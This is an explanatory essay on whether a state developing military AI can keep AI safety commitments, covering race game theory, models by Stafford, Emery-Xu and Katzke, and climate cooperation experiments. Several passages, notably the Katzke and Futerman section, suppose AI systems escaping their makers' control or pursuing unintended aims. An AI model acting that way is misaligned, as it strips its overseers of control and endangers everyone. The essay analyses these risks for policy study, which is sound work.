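# Can a state that builds military AI remain a cooperative partner in AI safety? The argument, the climate precedents and the record so far

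## What does it mean to be a cooperative partner in AI safety?

An AI safety regime is the set of agreed rules, channels and institutions that states use to try to limit the dangers of artificial intelligence. These dangers include accidents, such as operators losing control of a system, and misuse, such as using AI to help build a biological weapon. The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, do not yet share a binding regime. Existing efforts are scattered across national laws, voluntary frameworks and conferences, including the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026 (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

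Both countries also want AI for their armed forces, and people disagree about whether a state can build military AI and still follow shared safety rules. Sceptics expect such a state to drop its commitments once the stakes become clear, and they cite the climate agreements that great powers have left. Others think fear of a shared catastrophe can keep even rivals in an agreement. Judging either claim requires a clear definition of cooperation, because a state can fall short of it in several ways that look alike from outside.

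### What a regime could ask of a state

National rules already give a fair idea of what cooperation could involve. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), finds that the same few measures recur in Washington, Beijing, Brussels, Seoul and Abu Dhabi. One is a threshold for identifying frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. South Korea and China both use a reference point near 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the number of calculations used to train a model. Developers would test any model above the threshold for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. A US executive order of June 2026 directs federal agencies to design a voluntary version, under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release.

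A cooperative partner also reports serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act sets a deadline of about 72 hours for notifying the authorities, and GCSP proposes a similar deadline as a common standard. Reportable incidents could include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), an autonomous cyberattack that does harm, or a significant loss of control.

These rules are domestic, however. Most apply to companies, and several are voluntary. Two governments can each require testing at home without promising each other anything. An international regime would also have to require states to tell other governments about incidents, forgo certain uses of AI, and accept verification, in which one party checks that another is keeping its commitments.

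Little is being done at present to set limits and checks on AI. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, notes that few existing initiatives try to constrain the military integration of AI. According to the paper, China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential weights and training processes. The United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and it currently prefers to shield that industry from regulation altogether.

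### Why the same models serve civilian and military ends

A technology is dual use when it has both civilian and military uses. Frontier models are dual use in a strong sense because military use doesn't require a separate version. A model that can find flaws in a large body of code will find them both for an engineer who wants to repair them and for an intelligence service that wants to break in.

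In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military applications look almost the same, so a state can hide military work behind civilian work. AI is also deeply integrated into both sectors, so an inspector trying to tell the two apart would need to see algorithms, training data and patterns of deployment, which could reveal industrial secrets and military weaknesses. Arms control is easier for nuclear technology because its infrastructure is observable and has a narrow range of uses.

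Shulman and Armstrong (2011) had already contrasted nuclear weapons, which require rare materials and large specialised equipment, with AI research, which they said needs only skilled people and computing hardware. This contrast is now partly out of date. Chatham House cites a projection by OpenAI's chief executive that future frontier models could require $100 billion in capital per training run, and data centres on that scale are hard to hide. But it is still hard for outsiders to tell what a data centre is computing and for whom.

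### Degrees of cooperation, and ways of falling short

Talking is the least a cooperative state can do. It requires little and commits the state to nothing, though it may teach each side what the other fears. Notifying others of an incident goes further, because the state admits a failure and gives away information that a rival can use. Restraint means giving something up, for instance by not deploying a system that has failed its safety tests. A state that accepts verification lets others confirm that it is exercising that restraint.

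A state can cooperate on some subjects and not on others. It could, for example, report every loss-of-control incident within three days and still refuse any limit on its targeting software. Having military AI therefore does not settle whether a state is a cooperative partner. A more useful test is whether it makes significant commitments about a shared danger and keeps them when doing so goes against its other interests.

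States fail that test, or appear to, in different ways. Abstention means declining to make a commitment, as India did by never joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An exemption leaves certain activities, here those of armed forces, outside a regime's rules. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In a suspension, a party stops performing its duties without leaving the agreement, as Russia did in 2023 with New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States. In a withdrawal, a party leaves openly, as the United States did with climate accords, a departure that Chatham House counts among the blows to international institutions. In a secret violation, a party breaks the rules while appearing to comply, as the Soviet Union did when it ran a large biological weapons programme after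 joining the convention that banned such weapons.

Defection here means breaking, leaving, suspending or secretly evading a commitment already made. It can be legal, since many treaties allow a party to leave on notice. Declining to join an agreement doesn't count as defection, and neither does using an agreed exemption. India broke no promise under a treaty it had not joined, and a European army that uses AI under the AI Act's military exemption is keeping to what its government agreed. The distinction matters because the sceptics' prediction is about defection. A long list of abstainers would show that AI agreements are hard to conclude, but not whether states keep the ones they do conclude.

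### The sceptical argument

Set out in full, the argument has five steps.

1. Military value raises the reward for racing. If AI promises a decisive advantage, a government has reason to hurry, and to skimp on caution where caution costs time.
2. Secrecy prevents verification. The inspections that would prove compliance would also expose what each side most wants to hide, so neither side admits them, and each has to allow for the possibility that the other is cheating.
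3. A danger that becomes plain also proves the technology powerful. Salience is how near and serious a danger appears to governments and the public. An incident that raises the salience of AI risk also shows every general staff what AI can do.
4. The state therefore defects when cooperation matters most. Promises are cheap to keep while AI looks weak, and they become expensive at the moment when it looks decisive.
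5. Climate diplomacy shows the pattern. Governments made agreements, the warnings grew firmer, and great powers left all the same.

None of the writers behind these steps makes the whole argument. Shulman and Armstrong give the most developed version of the first step. They thought that drones and similar weapons would not greatly disturb the balance between leading militaries, because a state that lags slightly can still deter with older arms, including nuclear ones. They saw the larger advantage in AI that speeds up research. A government a few months ahead might be many technological generations ahead, perhaps far enough to disarm a nuclear rival safely. They also strengthened the second step by arguing that other states can punish a breach of a nuclear agreement after the fact, but a state that cheated its way to such a lead could ignore the sanctions.

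The third step goes back at least to a footnote by the philosopher David Chalmers, quoted in Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013). Chalmers had asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, whether the American military might try to prevent the creation of advanced AI because of its risks. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Chalmers added that one might expect an arms race once people recognised the potential consequences. The footnote reports a single conversation, and it concerns a decision to build AI when there was no treaty to defect from. Still, the reasoning is easy to recognise in President Trump's July 2026 remark about AI that "whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period".

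The clearest source for the fourth step is the economist James Miller, whom Luke Muehlhauser, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes at length in *Elites and AI: Stated Opinions* (2013). Miller imagines the American and Chinese militaries each choosing to develop superhuman AI slowly or quickly. They might agree to go slowly. But if the United States knows that China will keep to the agreement, it can gain by speeding up, and if it expects China to cheat, it will not want to be left behind. Miller calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated.

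The argument is weakest between its third and fourth steps. An alarming incident raises a government's estimates of both what the winner would gain and how likely the race is to ruin everyone, including the winner. The government has reason to speed up only if its estimate of the prize rises more than its estimate of the danger to itself. Nuclear history does not show which would rise more. Scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere and judged it extremely improbable, so their leaders never had to weigh a decisive weapon against a serious chance of destroying the world. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that the record shows relatively little about what leaders would do if they faced that choice.

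States' withdrawals from climate agreements support the fifth step only if there is evidence that the danger had become clearer to those states by the time they left, and some reason to think that a military rivalry over AI would affect governments in the same way.

### The opposing view

The opposing argument starts from accidents, because a system that escapes control threatens the state that built it along with everyone else. Anna Salamon of MIRI, whom Muehlhauser also quotes, contrasted this with the atomic bomb. She said that if Germany had built one and taken over the world, somebody would have profited, but "if AI runs away and kills everyone, there's nobody who profits". A government can believe this and still fear its rival, just as a navy prepares for both fires aboard its own ships and enemy attack.

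Armed forces also have a self-interested reason to want safe systems, since a commander has little use for a weapon that does not obey. Paul Christiano, a researcher in the same collection, expected the incentive to solve control problems to be comparable to the incentive to build more capable systems, for as long as the solutions remained unsatisfactory. That incentive alone only gives a state reason to make its own systems safe. The case for cooperation is that a rival's accident would harm it too, so each side has reason to care how careful the other is. Shulman and Armstrong thought the reasons for agreement were in some ways much stronger than in the nuclear case, because the world has lived with new nuclear powers, while the mere development of sufficiently advanced AI would put every state at risk.

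Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that rivals can cooperate while they compete, and he recommends a dialogue between Washington and Beijing on reducing AI risk. He thinks agreements that reward good conduct work best when the benefits are continuous and stop if a party misbehaves. He also advises a state that leads the race not to exaggerate the military potential of advanced AI to an insecure rival. This advice is relevant to the third step of the sceptics' argument, because how powerful a technology appears depends partly on what its owners claim about it.

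The opposing view reverses the sceptics' prediction about salience. Wilkinson and colleagues agree that geopolitical rivals cannot at present trust mutual limits on military capabilities, but they think an AI crisis could make coordination possible by shortening the time for decisions and weakening the vetoes that now block them. They cite the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which led to international norms on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to new rules for banks. They caution that crises often produce governance, but not reliably good governance. Sceptics could still object that neither example required governments to give up a military advantage, since Chernobyl was a civilian power station and the financial rules applied to banks. In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) object to waiting for a crisis and call for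 an international AI agency now.

The most confident recent statement comes from Thomas Greminger, director of the GCSP in Geneva. His *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) argues that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get strategic rivals to negotiate. It lists ozone depletion, infectious disease, climate change and nuclear proliferation as threats that hostile states have found ways to tackle, so both camps use climate as a precedent. Greminger also points to signs that the United States and China are exploring guardrails to keep the strongest models away from malign actors. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a protocol with Beijing for that purpose. Such a protocol would be real cooperation, but an easy kind, because keeping models from terrorists would not weaken either country's military.

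### Where the debate came from

This debate began before the AI systems it now concerns existed. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) was already responding to writers who said that competition between jurisdictions would make regulation of advanced AI fail, and who sometimes cited the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. Chalmers's footnote and the 2011 paper with Armstrong followed. In 2013 Muehlhauser and his colleagues at MIRI asked more broadly whether political and corporate leaders would handle the arrival of human-level AI well.

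Muehlhauser (2013), in *Will the world’s elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, listed climate change among the issues that elites had failed to handle wisely, alongside the Iraq War and the 2008 financial crisis. He then set out an "argument for hope", whose basic structure he credited to Shulman. It held that visible signals would probably precede dangerous AI, that elites tend to act on visible signals, and that personal and tribal selfishness might motivate them to reduce AI risk in a way that it does not motivate them to cut emissions. Muehlhauser did not endorse this argument. He replied that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and he put the chance of no visible signal at more than 10 per cent.

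The historical work behind the question appeared that September, in MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013); AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human breadth of ability. Jonah Sinick, who did the research, compared past cases with AGI on six points:

- whether the threat comes at an unpredictable time;
- whether the world has little experience of it;
- whether a good outcome needs difficult global coordination;
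- whether it needs long preparation;
- whether policy-makers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem;
- whether the stakes are global.

MIRI concluded that the history of climate policy probably gives limited insight into how leaders would treat AGI. The harms of climate change fall mostly on poor people in poor countries, so policy-makers have much less at stake personally, and the expected damage looked very small beside that from AI. The financial crisis seemed a closer analogy and gave "some small reason" for concern. Sinick had also summarised the first hundred pages of one book on chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. That case might show policy-makers solving a global risk surprisingly quickly, and it deserved more study. MIRI drew no confident conclusions from any of these cases.

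Although the climate comparison can be traced back to MIRI, the institute mostly set it aside. MIRI was also asking a broader question, whether leaders would act wisely, and hardly discussed whether a military power would break an agreement it had already made. The difference it found between the two dangers could both help and hinder cooperation, because leaders who expect AI to reach them personally have more reason to want it safe but also more reason to fear a rival getting it first. In the same year, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formalized that fear in a mathematical model in which competing teams skimp on safety to finish first.

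## Why would military rivalry make a state neglect safety?

A government that cares about safety can still neglect it. Testing a system takes time, and in a race the delay hurts only the state doing the testing, since its rival may finish first. The testing benefits both sides, since an accident could hurt both, but a state gains nothing from protecting its rival. Military rivalry adds to the pressure because each side counts the other's gain as its own loss.

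Models of technology races, such as the early *Racing to the Precipice*, quantify these pressures. Not all of them predict that rivals will neglect safety, and much depends on which of two games the rivals are playing.

### Two games that look alike

Suppose two states can each either hold back, developing AI slowly and testing it fully, or rush. In a prisoner's dilemma like Miller's, each state does better by rushing, whatever the other does. In an assurance game, each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so, and otherwise to rush. This section uses "rushing" instead of the game theorists' term "defecting", which can wrongly suggest that a state has broken a promise.

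Two rivals who are both rushing could be in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, and the remedies differ. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state gains by rushing even when it is certain its rival will hold back, so reassurance does not help. The payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty or the prospect of later retaliation. In an assurance game, a state will hold back if it is certain its rival will too, so inspections need only show each side what the other is doing.

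Some writers build the prisoner's dilemma into their assumptions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with a weight for how intense the rivalry is. A state that pauses for safety while its rival races therefore becomes less secure. But the formula has no term for a disaster. The paper treats domination by a rival as an immediate danger and misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend, as a more distant one. A state that also fears disaster could be in either game.

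### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two states compete for a military prize worth V to the winner. If both hold back or both rush, each has a 0.5 chance of winning. If only one rushes, it has a 0.9 chance. Rushing can also cause a disaster that lowers each state's payoff by D. The chance of disaster is zero if both hold back, 0.1 if one rushes and 0.15 if both do. A state's expected payoff is its chance of winning times V, minus the chance of disaster times D.

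| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 0.5V | 0.1V − 0.1D |
| **State rushes** | 0.9V − 0.1D | 0.5V − 0.15D |

If the rival holds back, rushing raises the state's chance of winning by 0.4 and the chance of disaster by 0.1. The state gains from rushing if 0.4V is more than 0.1D, which means D is below 4V. If the rival rushes, rushing too also raises the state's chance of winning by 0.4, but it adds only 0.05 to the existing chance of disaster, so the state gains if D is below 8V.

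So when D is below 4V, each state does better by rushing whatever its rival does, and the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. A government could fear the disaster three times as much as it wants the prize and still rush, because the prize is likely and the disaster is not. Between 4V and 8V, the states are in an assurance game, where each does better by holding back only if its rival does too. Above 8V, holding back is better even if the rival rushes.

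Now suppose a state that rushes alone is certain to win. Rushing then raises a state's chance of winning by 0.5, whether or not its rival is already rushing, and both limits rise.

| | Lone rusher wins with chance 0.9 | Lone rusher is certain to win |
|---|---|---|
| Rushing always pays | D below 4V | D below 5V |
| Assurance game | D between 4V and 8V | D between 5V and 10V |
| Holding back always pays | D above 8V | D above 10V |

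The weak point in the sceptical argument is its claim that an alarming incident would make states race harder. Whether it would depends on how the incident changes the ratio of the feared loss to the military prize. Suppose a government values the prize at 1 and the feared loss at 3. An incident that doubles the prize and triples the loss raises the ratio from 3 to 4.5, which turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, where restraint is possible. If the ratio starts at 5 and the incident doubles the prize but raises the loss by only half, the ratio falls to 3.75 and restraint is no longer possible. This arithmetic doesn't show which kind of incident is more likely, and experiments on climate-style dangers give only indirect evidence.

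In the assurance game, a state can have good reason to hold back without being sure that its rival will. With the original numbers, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will do the same is greater than 8V/D − 1. This threshold falls as the state's fear of the disaster grows, from 60 per cent when D is 5V to a third when D is 6V.

The width of the assurance range depends on the assumption that a second rusher adds less danger than the first. If each rusher carried an independent 10 per cent risk, the chance of disaster with two would be 19 per cent, and the range would shrink to between 4V and about 4.4V. If only the winner ever deployed its system, the range would be wider, because a second rusher would add little danger.

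### When a state that is behind takes the gamble

The two states in the example are identical, but real rivals are seldom equally matched. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that seek a decisive strategic advantage from a technology they do not yet know how to use safely. Each state's knowledge is ranked from one to three and may rise over time. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster that hits both sides. States have a reason to wait because the technology is perfectly safe and effective at the third level of knowledge.

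The model represents the strength of the rivalry as "enmity", the harm to a state from losing the race divided by the harm from a disaster. This is the inverse of the ratio in the worked example. Stafford and colleagues assume that enmity is below one, so each state would rather lose the race than suffer the disaster.

A state that is behind can wait and hope to catch up, though the leader may win first, or it can deploy a crude system now, at high risk because it understands the system so little. Deploying early makes sense only if defeat would be very harmful and the crude system has a fair chance of working. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard waits, and the shared risk rises if it catches up. A capable laggard deploys early when enmity is high. Catching up then lowers the risk, because the laggard can get the same performance from a system it understands better.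 The leader may also take more risk in response to early deployment, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

The United States has used export controls to keep China behind in advanced chips. If the model is right, controls that leave the laggard with no hope of winning make the race safer, but controls that leave it just close enough to gamble may make the race more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading their results as advice to widen or narrow a gap. They think reducing enmity may be better, since more enmity never lowers the risk in their model.

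They also find that safety research can backfire. In one of their numerical examples, where enmity is low, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17 per cent. Above about 20 per cent, they can settle into a safer pattern where neither deploys anything while one is behind, and both use the weaker version once they are level. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore raise the overall danger, an effect economists call risk compensation. This complicates any pact in which a leader shares safety knowledge. It is less of a worry between bitter rivals, who may already be deploying the most powerful version.

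Trust cannot develop in the model. A state's strategy can depend only on how much each side currently knows, so the state cannot reward its rival's past restraint or punish past haste. Each state is also a single decision-maker that does its own research at a fixed pace. The model leaves out companies with commercial reasons to hurry, and voters or generals who want different things.

### How decisive the race is, and what rivals know

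In the worked example, states needed a higher level of fear to hold back when a lone rusher was certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study this effect in general in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They use "decisiveness" to mean how much a small lead in a race raises the chance of winning it.

In their model each of two states has a fixed research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety comes at the expense of speed, so a state's performance in the race is its capability minus its safety level. The winner deploys the technology, and its safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster. A winner that chose 0.7 causes a disaster 30 per cent of the time. The chance that state *i* beats state *j* is

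Pr(*i* wins) = e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)),

where k is performance and m is decisiveness. With m at 1, a performance lead of 0.2 wins about 55 per cent of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. With m at 10 it wins about 88 per cent of the time, and a state has much more to gain by giving up a little safety.

The danger generally rises with decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove this for cases where states do not know each other's capabilities. When capabilities are public, their proof compares only the two extremes of decisiveness, and they use simulations for the values in between.

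They illustrate the point with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments thought the remaining steps were much clearer. Funding rose steeply, and the project went on to its first test despite the worry that it might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would explain the hurry just as well.

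Their other main result is that rivals' knowledge of each other's capabilities can either raise or lower safety. If capabilities become public, a state may learn that it is far behind and stop competing, which leaves the leader free to be careful. Or the two may learn that they are close and cut safety drastically. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by the enmity between the states, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a lead of 0.45 produces a safety level of 0.5. If the two states have equal capabilities, neither takes any safety precautions.

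Public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer on balance, except when decisiveness is high. In the main simulation, the effect reverses at a decisiveness of 6, where a performance lead of 0.2 wins about 77 per cent of the time. An AI safety regime that required states to disclose what their best models can do might thus make a race with a clear leader safer and a race between close rivals more dangerous. This challenges the common assumption that more openness is always safer, but only for openness about capabilities. The model does not include promises, so it does not test the effect of showing a rival that one has kept them.

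Secrecy can also lead a state to overestimate its rival. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly in response. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the case to show how a state that thinks it is behind will take risks when it cannot see its rival's true strength. However, the missile counts are evidence of a fast build-up, not of less care over safety.

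In the basic model, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests can cause one too, both states invest less in safety, because each receives a smaller share of the benefit from its own caution. This is free riding, or benefiting from others' efforts. This version may describe AI better than the basic model, since a system can also fail in a laboratory that loses the race.

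Emery-Xu and colleagues model domestic politics only as a difference in how much governments care about avoiding a disaster. They assume that democracies care more, and find that even a democracy lowers its safety level when it faces a rival that cuts corners on safety. They exclude private firms from the model and leave agreements between states to future work.

### Does a race to superintelligence defeat itself?

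These models treat the size of the prize and the size of the disaster as separate quantities. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the two rise together for the most advanced AI. They argue against the proposal that the United States should race to build artificial superintelligence, a system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the assumptions that advocates of a race need. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. They also assume that states know this, act rationally and care above all about their own survival. They derive three dangers from these assumptions.

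The race could start a war. A nuclear power that expected its deterrent to become useless soon would have reason to attack the rival's data centres before the work was finished. It might steal the model instead, which would end the leader's advantage. The winner could also lose control of the system it built. A system able to defeat every foreign army could defeat its owner's army too, and the rapid progress needed to gain such an advantage would leave little time to develop methods of control. Even a superintelligence that stayed under control would give whoever commanded it the means to overpower their own country's institutions, so an American victory could end the democracy it was meant to protect.

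Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, so they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

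Their own example shows how much depends on that small amount of trust. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it abstains, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about its survival will then build one and accept a one-in-ten risk to humanity. The sceptics' prediction holds here even though the government fully understands the danger.

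The argument is strongest against people who already accept its premises. It may not apply to a government that expects a large but gradual military benefit from AI, because that government has less to fear from a pre-emptive attack. The argument depends even more on its assumption about motives. Katzke and Futerman assume that states want security, and so gain little from racing against a rival that holds back. A state that wanted dominance for its own sake would value winning that race far more, and the prisoner's dilemma could return. The danger to democracy also may not deter leaders who expect to hold the new power themselves. Whether it does depends on domestic politics, which a model with one decision-maker per country leaves out.

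Katzke and Futerman agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They expect a superintelligence project to stand out because it would need enormous data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. But if superintelligence grew out of ordinary frontier models, the project might not stand out until late in its development.

### Firms that meet again and again

Private firms build most frontier AI, but none of these three papers includes them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a full pause to full speed, while the level of capability that society can handle safely rises at a fixed rate. The paper responds to a call in September 2026 by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to slow AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up.

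Because the firms react to each other over time, they can pause in ways that a single choice does not allow. In one pattern, a firm that is behind always races. The leader advances a certain distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. When the two are level, both pause unless they have already gone too far beyond the safe level, in which case they race. Repetition does not guarantee a pause, however. Under one simple assumption about how risk grows, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety improves almost as fast as capability can.

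A government could in principle pass laws that change the firms' payoffs, but no one can do the same for two rival states. It is less likely to pass such laws if it sees its own firms as competing in a military race. A model of this effect would need to include both firms and states.

### An experiment with human players

People may not calculate the way the players in these models do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a race game for money. They recruited 471 participants online between June 2024 and July 2025, and 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people, 44 per cent of them South African.

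Each participant acted as a company. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more in that round. After five rounds, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, and the player who had gone further won a prize worth £2. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. This risk grew with the share of rounds the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

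The game differs from a military race in two relevant ways. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so there was no shared disaster. The players also had no way to make an agreement, so the experiment did not test whether they would keep one. And because every player faced a rival, the experiment cannot show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected safer play when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but the rates of Unsafe choices after the opening round were almost identical, at 56.4 and 55.8 per cent (Cohen's d, a standard measure of the size of a difference, was −0.03). They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not. In a group they added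 later, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, the rate was 64.0 per cent, a small to moderate difference from the other groups (d was 0.34 and 0.32).

A higher risk thus reduced Unsafe play somewhat but did not come close to ending it. The rules help to explain why. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a player who chose Unsafe just once against a rival who always played Safe would win the whole prize, at a 10 per cent risk of losing everything. Emery-Xu and colleagues would expect corner-cutting in such a highly decisive race.

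The other findings come from exploratory analyses, which Fernández Domingos and Han carried out after their hypotheses failed. The clearest is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had done so in the round before. The odds were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. Players would be expected to match each other like this in an assurance game, although in any single round of this game Unsafe paid more whatever the opponent did. But in a model that allows each pair its own baseline rate of Unsafe play, the effect is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks.

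The evidence for the claim in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker still. In the fullest model, if both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (p = 0.048). Without an adjustment for the player's opening move, this result is no longer significant (p = 0.113). After choosing Unsafe themselves, however, players who were further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. Stafford and colleagues may be right that laggards can be dangerous, but this experiment gives only faint support for the idea.

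## Do states cooperate more once a danger is plain?

Sceptics assume that governments will respond to an alarming AI incident by racing harder, while their opponents assume that governments will cooperate. Either response is plausible, because an incident can increase both the harm governments fear from AI and the advantage they expect from winning the race.

Fear of a danger makes states more likely to restrain themselves. Leaders who had treated a disaster as speculation begin to weigh the harm it would do, and voters ask what they are doing about it. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 is the usual example. Fear leads to cooperation only if the disaster would hurt the state itself and other states' restraint would help prevent it.

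The prize effect makes cooperation less likely. An incident that shows how destructive a technology can be also shows governments that they could use it against an enemy. A government may then try to protect only itself, by building the weapon before its rival does or by building a defence, instead of trying to prevent the disaster everywhere.

Which effect is stronger depends on how an incident changes the ratio of feared loss to prize. If a laboratory lost control of a system and it wrecked the lab's own network, other governments would learn a lot about the danger and little about military uses. If one country's system disabled another's air defences, militaries everywhere would learn that the technology works.

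### Paying to avoid a shared loss

The fear effect is the easier one to test in a laboratory. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students into 30 groups of six. Each player started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left; otherwise, they risked losing all of it. The chance of loss was 90 per cent for ten groups, 50 per cent for another ten and 10 per cent for the rest.

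At 90 per cent, five of the ten groups reached the target and the other five narrowly missed it. At 50 per cent only one group succeeded, and at 10 per cent none did.

The stakes explain much of this. A player who paid a fair share of €20 kept €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody paid, each player would keep an average of €4 at a 90 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. Only the groups facing the highest risk had a clear reason to pay. Fear made them pay more, but half of them still failed, even though success would have left each player with five times as much as paying nothing.

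### Where the disaster begins

People may know that a disaster is possible without knowing how bad it would be or how far they can go before causing it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested these two kinds of uncertainty separately with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg. The instructions did not mention climate.

The students played in groups of ten. Each could contribute to a common pool by buying up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, every player lost a large sum. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged individual contributions, neither of which was binding.

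| What players knew | Loss per player | Threshold in chips | Average pool | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss and threshold | €15 | 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | €10 to €20 | 150 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | €15 | 100 to 200 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | €10 to €20 | 100 to 200 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. Uncertainty about the threshold ruined cooperation, even though the players in those groups proposed higher targets than the others. When players knew the threshold, 98 per cent contributed at least what they had pledged, but when they didn't know it, about four in five contributed less than they had pledged.

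The arithmetic of a single chip shows why. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and each of the other nine players has bought 15 chips. A player who buys 14 instead of 15 saves 95 cents, which is the €1 price less the 5-cent payment the chip would have earned, but loses €15 in the disaster that follows. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200. Each chip above 100 lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer. With the 5-cent payment, the buyer gets 20 cents for €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so the group would gain by buying every chip, but no single player gains by buying one, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma instead of the assurance game it was when the threshold was known.

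Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when states know where the threshold is and would lose a great deal by crossing it, the threat of catastrophe deters cheating as a penalty clause would, because a state that cheats brings the disaster on itself.

At these prices, a player gains from buying a €1 chip only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) looked for such a dividing line by varying the range in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. According to a summary of the results by Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, no group avoided catastrophe when the threshold could lie anywhere between 140 and 160, but four groups in ten did when the range was 145 to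 155.

A larger loss could also restore the incentive, but with the threshold anywhere between 100 and 200, buying a €1 chip would benefit the buyer only if the loss were above €95, more than six times the loss in the experiment. A government that thought an AI accident could end its existence might therefore find restraint worthwhile even if the threshold were very uncertain.

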